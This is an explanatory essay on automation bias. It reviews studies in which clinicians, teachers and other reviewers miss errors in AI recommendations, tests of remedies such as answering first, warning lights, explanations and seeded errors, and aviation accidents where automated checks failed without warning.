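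Dratsch and colleagues had no unaided group, so the drop between the last two columns combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. If the beginners would have got 60% right on their own, the right suggestions added 20 points and the wrong ones took away 40. If they would have got 40% right, the right suggestions added 40 points and the wrong ones took away 20. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) explains that a BI-RADS category is not a diagnosis, so a wrong category does not always mean a missed cancer.

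An eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews has the missing comparison. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. This agrees with the earlier experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, in which a sham "normal" result made radiologists miss lung cancers they otherwise found. Both studies were small, and the eye-tracking researchers deliberately included more AI errors than a screening service would see.

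Some evidence suggests that experience does protect reviewers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels of the brain. On scans where the AI reported a false finding, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both with and without it. Thirty readings are too few to show that experts are immune, but the result is a reason not to assume that every expert reacts as Dratsch's five did. A false aneurysm may also be easier to dismiss than a wrong category, because the AI marks a particular spot that the reader can check.

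The mammogram study offers some support for the self-doubt explanation, because people who trust the AI's judgment far more than their own will naturally defer to it. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the inexperienced radiologists gave the AI's accuracy a median score of nine out of ten and their own ratings two.

But people who follow wrong advice don't always feel unsure. *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021), a pilot study, tested general practitioners on skin lesions. When the AI was wrong, the share of correct diagnoses fell by 24 points after the GPs saw its answer, while their confidence rose by 5.7 points. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists who were confident when working alone relied on the AI less, but those who were confident while using it relied on it more. One possible explanation is that self-doubt makes people receptive to advice,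 and agreeing with it then restores their confidence. If that is right, asking doctors "are you sure?" after they have seen the AI's answer will not identify the cases that need a second look.

### Physicians with training in AI

A hospital might try to fix these problems by training its physicians. In 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training. The training covered what language models can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate their output critically. NEJM AI published the results in 2026.

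Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use ordinary reference sources and read recommendations from GPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers placed clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group a participant was in graded the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

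The physicians who received unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those whose advice contained seeded errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The first group's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group.

A wrong recommendation probably lowered the scores of those who read it by more than 14 points. If the score is an average over six cases and only three contained errors, a 14-point difference overall means about 28 points on those three. NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, adds that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT at all, and the errors can hardly have misled physicians who never read them.

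These physicians were still vulnerable after 20 hours of AI training, including practice in judging a model's output. The trial can't show that such training doesn't work, because everyone in it had taken the course, as Sánchez points out. Physicians without the training might have done much worse. The trial also had no group working without the model, so some of the difference may be the loss of good advice on three cases, as in the mammogram study.

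Not every experiment with written advice has found a drop in accuracy. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes a study in which physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale.

### When patients' outcomes contradict the system

The physicians in these experiments had to spot each error from the case alone. At work, a doctor may also find out later what happened to the patient, and could learn from that not to trust the system. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians learn this way in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*.

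Researchers recruited physicians online, 105 for one experiment and 118 for another, and asked them to treat an invented disease with an invented drug. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients, one at a time. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The drug worked equally well in both groups, so the AI's labels were uninformative.

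In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated how effective the drug was for each group, from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates, 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

| | Label | Share of patients treated | Effectiveness rating | Correct rating |
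|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works | High sensitivity | 89.3% | 69.5 | 50 |
| | Low sensitivity | 55.7% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Drug is useless | High sensitivity | 78.3% | 67.6 | 0 |
| | Low sensitivity | 36.8% | 47.2 | 0 |

The labels changed both what the physicians did and what they believed. Physicians who considered the AI more reliable did not follow its labels more closely. Similarly, the breast-screening software affected readers who distrusted it.

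Reviewers miss these errors partly because following a wrong label can produce evidence in its favour. In the first experiment, the average physician treated far more of the "high sensitivity" patients than of the "low sensitivity" patients. Because the drug worked, about 65% of the "high sensitivity" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others. A physician who relied on a general impression of who was getting better would think the AI had been right. To find the error, the physician had to compare recovery rates among treated patients only, which were 70% in both groups. If the physician had treated the "low sensitivity" patients as often as the others, about five more of every 30 would have recovered.

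Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians may have been sensible to defer to the AI. They knew nothing about the disease, and nobody had told them that the AI was experimental. Doctors also learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Even so, the researchers argue, the final ratings should have reflected the recoveries that the physicians had watched.

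That reply is stronger for the mistake in the first experiment than for the one in the second. A typical physician in the first experiment treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other, so chance alone could easily produce a difference of 20 points or more between the two recovery rates. Someone who began by trusting the labels could reasonably still believe in a moderate difference. In the second experiment, the physicians rated a useless drug as moderately effective, even though 60 patients were plenty to show that it did not work that well. This was the clearer failure to learn, but it isn't mainly about AI, because people often credit a treatment when most patients would have recovered anyway. The experiment also had no group without labels, so we can't tell how much the AI added.

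### How far the four experiments go

Wrong output affected the participants' judgement in every experiment, whether the task involved sounds, images, written cases or treatment decisions. It did so despite the radiologists' long experience, the course taken by the physicians in Pakistan, and immediate feedback from patients. These results are a serious problem for the claim that a professional's qualifications are a sufficient safeguard.

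Reviewers do catch some errors that nobody flags. Participants in the heart-sound experiment overrode more than half of the labels in the block where all were wrong. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, covers 13 studies that separated right advice from wrong. Some found that participants agreed with wrong recommendations less often than with right ones, so their sensitivity was above zero. Some also found that experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow wrong advice.

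How often reviewers miss errors in practice is much less certain. The AI was wrong in 12 of 40 test cases for the radiologists, 20 of 40 for the heart-sound participants, and 3 of 6 for the physicians with seeded errors. Hospitals would not knowingly keep a system that was wrong this often. With a lower error rate, reviewers would have fewer chances to become suspicious and more reason to trust the system, so they might catch a smaller share of the errors. But a doctor at work can also examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, and these experiments were not designed to test whether those checks would make up for the added trust.

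## The view that a better-designed review restores detection

People who hold this view accept that reviewers miss errors nobody flags, but they blame the way hospitals arrange the review. The doctor at the heart-sound screen sees the label first, has no sign of which labels are doubtful, and rarely learns of a missed error. They argue that the same doctor will catch more errors if the hospital changes those conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lends this some support, finding that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

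A redesign can look better than it is if it only makes reviewers suspicious of everything, because they will catch more errors but also reject more correct answers. The most useful studies therefore score reviewers separately on correct and incorrect advice, but some prominent trials don't.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt quick judgements, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). A doctor who writes down "murmur" before seeing the software's label can compare the two.

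Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested the idea on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI made suggestions but picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others had to answer first, wait for the suggestion, or ask for it.

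| | Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Found it across all questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| AI with an explanation | 8% | 56% |
| AI with cognitive forcing | 27% | 57% |

On the questions where the AI was wrong, forcing recovered 19 of the 41 points that people lost by seeing its suggestion, without lowering overall accuracy. But people without the AI still did nearly twice as well on those questions as people given the AI with forcing.

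A newer experiment had a better result. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, gave trainee teachers in China 12 classroom scenarios and asked them to choose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Half of the AI's recommendations contained a plausible teaching error. When the advice was misleading, trainees who answered before seeing it chose the right plan and reason 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the advice first. When the advice was good, the answer-first group scored 65.2% and the advice-first group 66.2%. On the misleading items, the answer-first group did about as well as trainees who had no AI, so this review met the unaided standard.

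The trainees also became better at telling good advice from bad. If any departure from a recommendation in the final answer counts as flagging it, answering first raised the hit rate from 53% to 74%, while the false-alarm rate stayed at about 34%. Sensitivity (d′) roughly doubled, from 0.50 to 1.04.

The main evidence on the other side is the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, which found no overall benefit from answering first. In the last block, the answer-first group did 12.5 points worse. With only 24 people in each group, a rough 95% interval for that difference runs from 27 points worse to 2 points better. That is hard to reconcile with a benefit as large as the 16 points in Yan's study, but forcing people to answer first may have done harm or had no effect. The mismatched pictures also made the last block an unusual test.

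A difference between the two tasks might explain the results. Yan's trainees could compare the AI's reasoning with the facts of the scenario. The heart-sound software gave only "normal" or "abnormal", so a doctor who disagreed had no reasoning to check and could only weigh a faint sound against a stated accuracy of 96%. If this explanation is right, answering first helps when the reviewer can find out why the two answers differ, but nobody has tested this directly.

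Other results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias among 373 participants. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 US physicians answer either before or after consulting a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians scored 75% with ordinary references, 82% when they answered first and 85% when they consulted the AI first. The last two scores did not differ significantly overall, but the AI-first group scored 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored close to 90%, so the study mostly tested how well physicians use good advice.

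In the study by Everett and colleagues, physicians in the answer-first group pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse the case independently, but the transcripts suggested that the physicians' answers influenced it. A hospital that wants two separate opinions also has to keep the doctor's answer from the AI.

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* describes clinicians who diagnosed ear images, saw an AI's diagnosis and could then revise their own. Across 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 of their errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. The published counts imply that clinicians who were right at first kept their answer between 59% and 72% of the time when the AI was wrong. But when clinicians rejected the AI's advice, their final diagnosis was correct in only 31.7% of cases.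 Some may have defended their first answer because they had already committed to it, when they should have reconsidered.

### A warning light from other models

Reviewers who answer first still get no hint about which outputs to doubt. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tried to provide one with a traffic-light signal. All 72 physicians in the trial had AI training, as did those in the group's earlier experiment with seeded errors. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a coloured light for each case.

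According to the ClinicalTrials.Veeva registry entry, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the light's colour. Red meant the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange that it was at least that high but below 100%, and green that it was 100%. One of the three raters was therefore the same model the physicians were consulting.

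The physicians with the light scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). That figure covers all six cases, so it does not show that the physicians caught more errors. If the whole gain came from the three cases with wrong recommendations, their scores on those cases rose by about 15 points. If the gain was spread evenly, half of it came from cases with no seeded error. Some of the gain may also have come from the accuracy figure at the top of the screen, which only the group with the light saw.

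Under the scoring rules reproduced in Syfrah (2026), the most accurate top diagnosis earned 18 points, while each plausible alternative, supporting finding or next step earned at most one. If a case carried about 30 points, one extra correct diagnosis in every eight cases could account for the whole 7.6-point gain.

The overall score also doesn't measure how physicians responded when the light was wrong. A green light on a bad recommendation should be rare, because one doubtful rating turns the light orange. But a wrong recommendation that all three models rated fairly convincing would also be orange, the same colour as many good ones. Errors may have been easier for the raters to detect in the trial than they would be in a clinic, because the researchers had inserted them. A model's own mistakes may be harder for it, or for similar models, to detect.

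An aid's failure to flag an error matters because people tend to search less when it gives no warning, as Skitka's students did in the flight task. In the earlier example, 1,000 outputs contain 20 errors, and the overseer catches 8 of them without help. Suppose that with a warning light the overseer catches 80% of the errors it marks red but only 20% of the others. If the light marks 14 of the 20 errors, the overseer catches about 12. If it marks only 6, the overseer catches between 7 and 8, slightly fewer than without the light.

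### Explanations and citations

An explanation could help by giving the reviewer something to check. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A doctor can check "potassium is high" against the laboratory sheet in seconds. But to check "this shadow suggests pneumonia", the doctor has to read the X-ray, which is the original task.

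*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested AI explanations with hospital clinicians who assessed nine patients with acute respiratory failure. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw explanations with the AI's predictions and 231 did not. Accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when a standard model came with explanations, but models that the researchers had deliberately biased seriously lowered it. The explanations showed clinicians that the biased models were using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but according to the University of Michigan this did not help them recover from the drop in accuracy.

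Later studies have found little improvement in accuracy. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's prediction. Adding an explanation raised it to 88.5%, but that further gain was not statistically significant. Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, tried four formats with 22 doctors and found no significant difference in accuracy. Average accuracy was at least 95.5% even with the less reliable AI, so there was little room to improve. Doctors did trust some formats more than others, and they most trusted explanations that highlighted text. A designer who used trust to choose a format would pick highlighting without any evidence that it helps doctors catch errors.

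Citations may even make people more likely to accept a model's errors. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly on their own and 82.6% with a language model's help. The researchers also looked at whether the model's answer came with a source that supported it.

| When the physician and the model disagreed | Without a supporting citation | With a supporting citation |
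|---|---|---|
| Physician adopted the model's correct answer | 34% | 77% |
| Physician resisted the model's wrong answer | 92% | 35% |

Physicians adopted 77% of the correct answers and failed to resist 65% of the wrong ones when a citation supported the answer, compared with 34% and 8% when none did. Citations made physicians much more willing to follow the model but apparently no better at telling when it was right. This comparison is weaker than a randomised one because the physicians judged whether a source supported an answer, and those who already found an answer convincing may have been more inclined to say that it did.

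### Labels that identify the author as AI

A simpler proposal is to tell people that a machine produced the output, so that they read it more critically. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested such a label on 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10, attributed to either a colleague or an AI, and could change the mark. The exercise had five parts, and the screen listed which ones were right. In the version where the mark was too harsh, four parts were right and the fair mark was 8.

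Monash Business School reports that teachers were less likely to correct a harsh mark when it was labelled as AI-generated. The label widened the gap between the revised mark and the fair one by 22%, but it made little difference when the original mark was too generous. Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark.

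Detecting this error took almost no skill, since the screen showed which parts were right. The teachers who left the harsh mark alone probably deferred to the AI. Megalokonomou suggests that people take strictness from an AI as a sign of competence. The teachers were responding to one imaginary case and had no student to answer to, so they may be more careful with real marks. Still, a label meant to make people cautious may instead encourage them to accept the AI's judgment.

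*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested labels in a different setting, on policy messages shown to 1,601 people. According to Hedrih (2026), most participants believed the labels, but the messages were just as persuasive with an AI label as with a human one. The participants were members of the public reading arguments, so the result is weak evidence about professionals who have a duty to check. But a label that is the same on every output, like a general warning about over-trust, can't show professionals which outputs are wrong.

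### Placing errors on purpose

Airport security uses seeded errors in a technique called threat image projection. Software on an X-ray machine occasionally inserts the image of a gun or bomb into the picture of a real bag. The screener presses a button on seeing it, and the machine then shows that the weapon was not real. Supervisors learn how often each screener notices these images, and screeners get practice with objects that almost never turn up in real luggage.

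A hospital could do something similar by mixing a few wrong labels with the real ones, then correcting them as soon as the doctor signs off. The doctor would then see errors more often. In the earlier example, adding 20 seeded errors to the 20 real ones doubles the number of wrong outputs. By the formula for β*, that halves the strength of evidence needed to justify a flag. An overseer who adjusted fully to the higher error rate would catch about 12 of the 20 real errors instead of 8, but would also raise about 123 false alarms instead of 49. To do better, the overseer would have to learn from the feedback what wrong outputs look like.

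Seeding also lets the hospital measure a doctor's hit rate directly, although this takes time. If the true rate is 40%, 50 seeded errors give an estimate accurate to within about 14 percentage points. At 20 seeded errors per 1,000 outputs, the doctor would have to review 2,500 outputs to encounter that many.

The seeded errors must also resemble the errors that the system makes. In *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, researchers placed 12 errors in an AI-generated report of about 1,200 words. Four were false or misattributed citations, four were logical fallacies and four were conclusions that did not fit the evidence. Researchers can then measure a separate hit rate for each type, which is useful because someone who is good at spotting fallacies may never check a reference. Similarly, a doctor who practises on missed murmurs may get no better at noticing that a recording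 belongs to the wrong patient.

The student study and the trials of AI-trained physicians used seeded errors to measure detection, but none of them tested whether regular seeding keeps a professional alert over months of reviewing a reliable AI. The airport practice makes it plausible that it would, but a screener looks for a fairly short list of dangerous objects, while a language model can be wrong about almost anything in a patient's notes.

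### Giving each case to a person or a machine

Another option is to give each case to either the doctor or the AI instead of pairing them. The main evidence comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025), in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI gave the probability of each disease, so the radiologists could see when it was uncertain.

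The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, while seeing the clinical history did. Radiologists did better with the AI when it was confident and worse when it was uncertain. This raises doubts about the common suggestion, which Schlicker and colleagues also make, that systems should display their uncertainty to help people catch errors.

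Agarwal and colleagues trace the problem to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of their own reading when both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist starts with even odds of pneumonia, and a shadow on the film raises them to two to one. The AI's prediction, based on the same shadow, is also two to one. Treating the two readings as independent would put the odds at four to one, or 80%. But if both rest entirely on the shadow, the odds are still two to one, or 67%, and the radiologist has counted the shadow twice. In the researchers' model, giving the AI too little weight only wastes some of its value, while double counting can make the radiologist less accurate than with no AI.

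The finding that radiologists gave the AI too little weight is compatible with the mammogram experiment, where they often followed wrong suggestions. A radiologist who can't tell good advice from bad may too often ignore the AI when it is right and follow it when it is wrong.

Using these results, Agarwal and colleagues worked out who should read each case. They assigned most cases to the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction. They would assign many more to radiologists with the prediction if radiologists combined it correctly with their own evidence. In *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), Moehring describes a similar problem among fact-checkers. When the AI was very confident, fact-checkers who could see its score did worse than the AI alone. They sometimes overrode the AI even when it gave a statement a 95% chance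 of being true.

Simple arithmetic shows when removing the reviewer improves accuracy. Let p be the share of outputs that are wrong, and assume that a flag on a wrong output corrects it while a flag on a correct output spoils it. The reviewer then fixes a share pH of all outputs and spoils a share (1 − p)F. Removing the reviewer leaves fewer errors if

$$p < \frac{F}{H + F}$$

With the earlier hit rate of 40% and false-alarm rate of 5%, the limit is about 11%, well above that system's error rate of 2%, so the reviewer lowers accuracy. But every mistake counts equally toward accuracy. The reviewer is still worthwhile if fixing an error matters more than about six times as much as spoiling a correct output, or if a flag leads to another test.

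Automating a case also gives up what the radiologists in Agarwal's experiment gained from the clinical history, which the AI never saw.

Assigning cases by the AI's confidence creates a more serious problem for unsignalled errors. People review the low-confidence cases and the AI decides the rest, so nobody sees a case where it is confidently wrong. This may be acceptable while confident answers are almost always right, but a malfunction could make them less reliable without lowering the AI's stated confidence. Without a reviewer, all ten wrong labels in the last heart-sound block would have gone through, instead of about four.

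A hospital could guard against this by sending a random sample of the automated cases to radiologists who do not see the AI's answer. Comparing the two sets of readings would reveal a large fall in accuracy if the sample was big enough, but only after some patients outside the sample had received wrong results.

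## How aviation guards against instruments and automation that are wrong without warning

A hospital that hides the AI's answer or plants errors among its outputs still needs someone to notice the real error in time. People who hold the fourth view instead want an independent check, with a rule for what happens when it contradicts the system, so that an error the doctor misses does no harm. Airlines partly apply this idea. An airliner carries two or three of each important sensor and compares many of them automatically, and its two pilots are supposed to check each other. Four crashes, two of them of the same aircraft model, show where these protections fail.

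### How a disagreement becomes an alert

An airliner measures its speed with pitot tubes, which face forward and sense the pressure of the oncoming air. The captain's display, the first officer's display and a standby instrument each use a separate tube. A computer compares the captain's and first officer's readings and shows an alert if they differ by more than a set limit for a set time, even if neither pilot suspects a fault. On the Boeing 737, the limit is 5 knots for 5 seconds.

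With two readings x₁ and x₂ and a limit δ, the alert condition is

$$|x_1 - x_2| > \delta$$

The limit involves the same trade-off as an overseer's threshold, but large instrument errors are much easier to detect. For example, vanes on an aircraft measure angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that angle gets too high, the aircraft stalls, meaning that the wing no longer produces enough lift. Suppose each vane's reading scatters around the true angle with a standard deviation of 1 degree. The difference between two healthy vanes then has a standard deviation of about 1.4 degrees and would exceed a limit of 5.5 degrees about once in 10,000 comparisons. If one vane were stuck 20 degrees too high, the difference would exceed the limit practically every time. Sensitivity (d′) for that error is about 14, compared with 1.39 for the overseer in the earlier example. Smaller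 errors can still go undetected, since a vane that is 3 degrees off would push the difference past the limit in only about 4% of comparisons.

Comparing two sensors can show that one is wrong, but not which one. With three, a computer can take the middle value. If three airspeed sensors read 250, 252 and 110 knots, it uses 250 and ignores the 110. But if ice blocks two of them and the readings are 110, 112 and 250, the computer uses 112 and ignores the only correct reading.

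Multiplying two sensors' failure rates underestimates how often both will fail if they share a cause of failure, such as ice. Multiplying a doctor's error rate by a machine's can mislead for the same reason. If each sensor fails on one flight in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both fail on one flight in a million. If one failure in ten comes from a cause that disables both, they fail together on about one flight in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

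Automatic checks can also miss an error that takes an unusual form. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) describes Qantas flight 72, on which the aircraft's electronics sent some data with the wrong label. The resulting false angle-of-attack values were too brief for the validation to catch.

### What the crew adds

An airspeed alert doesn't give the pilots their true speed. They first disconnect the autopilot and the autothrottle, which controls engine power, because both may be acting on a wrong airspeed. Then they set a nose angle and a power level that together produce a safe speed. On a 737 with its flaps retracted, that is 4 degrees above the horizon and 75% fan speed. Once the aircraft is steady, they compare each airspeed reading with the speed listed in a table for that angle and power. Nose angle comes from gyroscopes and fan speed from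 sensors in the engine. Ice in the pitot tubes can make the airspeed readings wrong but affects neither of these, so the crew has an independent way to work out airspeed.

The two pilots also divide the work. One flies the aircraft or manages the autopilot while the other monitors. The monitoring pilot calls out any deviation, for example by saying "speed", and expects a correction. If none comes, the monitoring pilot calls again and, if necessary, takes control.

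Airlines also use fixed checkpoints. In poor visibility, the aircraft should be stable and its landing preparations finished by 1,000 feet. Otherwise, the crew should abandon the landing and climb away. This rule can help even when a fault the crew hasn't noticed has delayed them, because they should climb away whatever the cause of the delay.

### Turkish Airlines 1951: a fault with no warning

In February 2009, a Boeing 737-800 was approaching Amsterdam with the autopilot on. It had two radio altimeters, which measure height by bouncing radio waves off the ground, and the left one was reading −8 feet. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) explains that the autothrottle used the left altimeter and would switch to the right one only if the left system registered an error. The left system classed −8 feet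 as valid, so the autothrottle kept using the left altimeter and no warning appeared.

The right altimeter had the correct height throughout, and the first officer's screen displayed it. But the autothrottle on 737s of this generation from before 2005 did not compare the two altimeters' readings, according to Dekker's study for the Board, *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (2009).

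As the aircraft descended from 2,000 feet, the autothrottle entered a mode that cuts the engines to idle just before touchdown, normally below 27 feet. Air traffic control had turned the aircraft towards the runway late and kept it high, so the crew needed to lose both height and speed and expected the engines to be at idle. FlightGlobal's *Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 stalled as faulty altimeter triggered thrust cut* quotes the investigators as saying that this manoeuvre "obscured" the change of mode. The screen showed "RETARD", but it showed the same word for a different mode that pilots use in ordinary descents.

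Dekker found that the aircraft did what the crew wanted for 70 seconds. It then kept slowing down when it should have held its speed. The speed fell below the selected 144 knots while the crew were finishing the landing checklist. At 126 knots the frame of the speed display changed colour and began to flash. Nobody reacted until 460 feet, when the control column shook to warn of a stall. The first officer pushed the throttles forward, but the captain took over, probably interrupting him, and the autothrottle pulled the throttles back to idle. Full power came nine seconds after the warning, too late to recover. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots in the cockpit.

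Dekker stresses how hard it is to notice that something has failed to happen, and an old simulator experiment supports him. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on failure detection, reports that pilots in the experiment missed 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot stopped controlling the aircraft during a landing approach, but only 5 of 216 in which it slowly steered the aircraft off course. A caution light reduced the misses. A later experiment with 24 pilots found that they responded to a violent roll within 5 seconds but took between 13 and 263 seconds to respond to a slow drift in the instrument that shows the aircraft's attitude.

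The crew of flight 1951 knew that something was wrong with the left altimeter and had discussed it on the way down. They were using the right-hand autopilot, which has its own altimeter, and their training and manuals gave them reason to think that this was enough. But the autothrottle took its height from the left altimeter whichever autopilot was flying. This was not in the manuals, so the crew could not tell that the false reading would affect the autothrottle.

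After the crash, the Board asked Boeing whether a rule for radio altimeter faults found before departure should also apply in flight. Under the rule, crews with a broken radio altimeter could not use the associated autopilot or autothrottle for landing. Boeing replied that a checklist has to start from a failure that an alert or fault warning identifies, and this failure had neither. Most of aviation's emergency checklists are likewise of no use until something has signalled the fault.

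The two investigations differ on how much to expect of the pilots. The Board concluded that the pilots failed to monitor their speed and nose angle, and should have abandoned the landing because the checklist was unfinished at 1,000 feet. Dekker answers that the captain had nearly 11,000 hours on the 737 and that the airline's training at least matched the industry standard, so other crews could have missed the same problem. He objects to Boeing's later advice that pilots watch the automation more closely and intervene earlier, because this would "leave a single-failure pathway in place".

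Climbing away at 1,000 feet, as the rule required, would very probably have saved the aircraft even if nobody ever understood the fault. But a busy crew can fail to follow a rule, as this one did, and comparing the two altimeters would have revealed the false reading before the speed began to fall.

Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, relies more on the display, which he wants to show what the automation is trying to do, whether its data are valid and how to intervene. If the display on flight 1951 had shown that the engines were idling for touchdown at −8 feet, the crew would have had an obvious error to react to.

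### The Boeing 737 MAX: one sensor and too many alarms

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both aircraft had a system called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the angle of attack was too high. Each had two angle-of-attack vanes, but MCAS acted on the reading from only one.

According to Van Paassen and colleagues, MCAS activated when the measured angle of attack passed a threshold, the autopilot was off and the flaps were fully retracted. It then adjusted the tail for 8.5 seconds to push the nose down, and repeated this for as long as the conditions held. A vane stuck at a high angle could therefore trigger it repeatedly.

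Boeing's designers and test pilots had expected crews to respond to an MCAS failure with the checklist for runaway trim, a known problem in which the tail surface moves when it shouldn't. But the false reading also set off many other alarms and instrument errors, none of which identified the cause, and the pilots were already trying to diagnose those when MCAS began to act. The 737 MAX was supposed to alert pilots when the vanes' readings differed, but because of a software mistake the alert worked only on aircraft whose airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack display, and most airlines had not bought it.

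The aircraft's motion, as well as a second vane, could have shown that the vane feeding MCAS was faulty. Van Paassen and colleagues imagine a person watching the signal that went to MCAS. It would have indicated a stall from the start of the flight, while the aircraft accelerated and climbed normally, so anyone who understood how aircraft fly would have blamed the vane. The pilots could not make this comparison because their instruments did not display the signal.

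In the redesigned system, MCAS activates only if the two vanes agree to within 5.5 degrees, and only once for each episode of high angle of attack. This is a much stronger protection than an alert would have been, because MCAS stays off when the vanes disagree, whether or not the pilots have noticed. The pilots lose its help when a vane fails, but this is acceptable because they can fly the aircraft without it.

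### Air France 447: a fault that was signalled

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the pitot tubes, which measure airspeed, on an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The tubes shared this weakness, but they did not all give the same false speed at once, so comparing their readings still exposed the problem. The autopilot disconnected and a warning sounded. According to the final report by France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, valid readings returned within about a minute. The crew needed only to hold the nose angle and power steady.

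Instead, the pilot flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled. A stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never treated the situation as a stall or carried out the procedure for unreliable airspeed. Less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft hit the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

A validity check made matters worse by stopping the stall warning when the aircraft was deep in the stall. The aircraft's computers rejected angle-of-attack data whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed rose, the data became valid and the warning came back.

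The comparison between sensors detected the disagreement, so this crew did not have to find a hidden error. But the system then suddenly handed control to two pilots who did not understand the situation. The captain was resting and returned about a minute and a half later. A disagreement between sensors is safest when the system can respond by doing less, as the redesigned MCAS does. If the system instead hands a person the whole job, detection helps only if that person can do it at short notice.

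### The engine fire that wasn't there

No automatic comparison covers everything in a cockpit, so pilots often have to check one indication against another themselves. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, tested whether they do. Experienced pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits flew a simulator in which the alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. Virtually all of them shut the engine down, even though the researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of an engine fire, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000).

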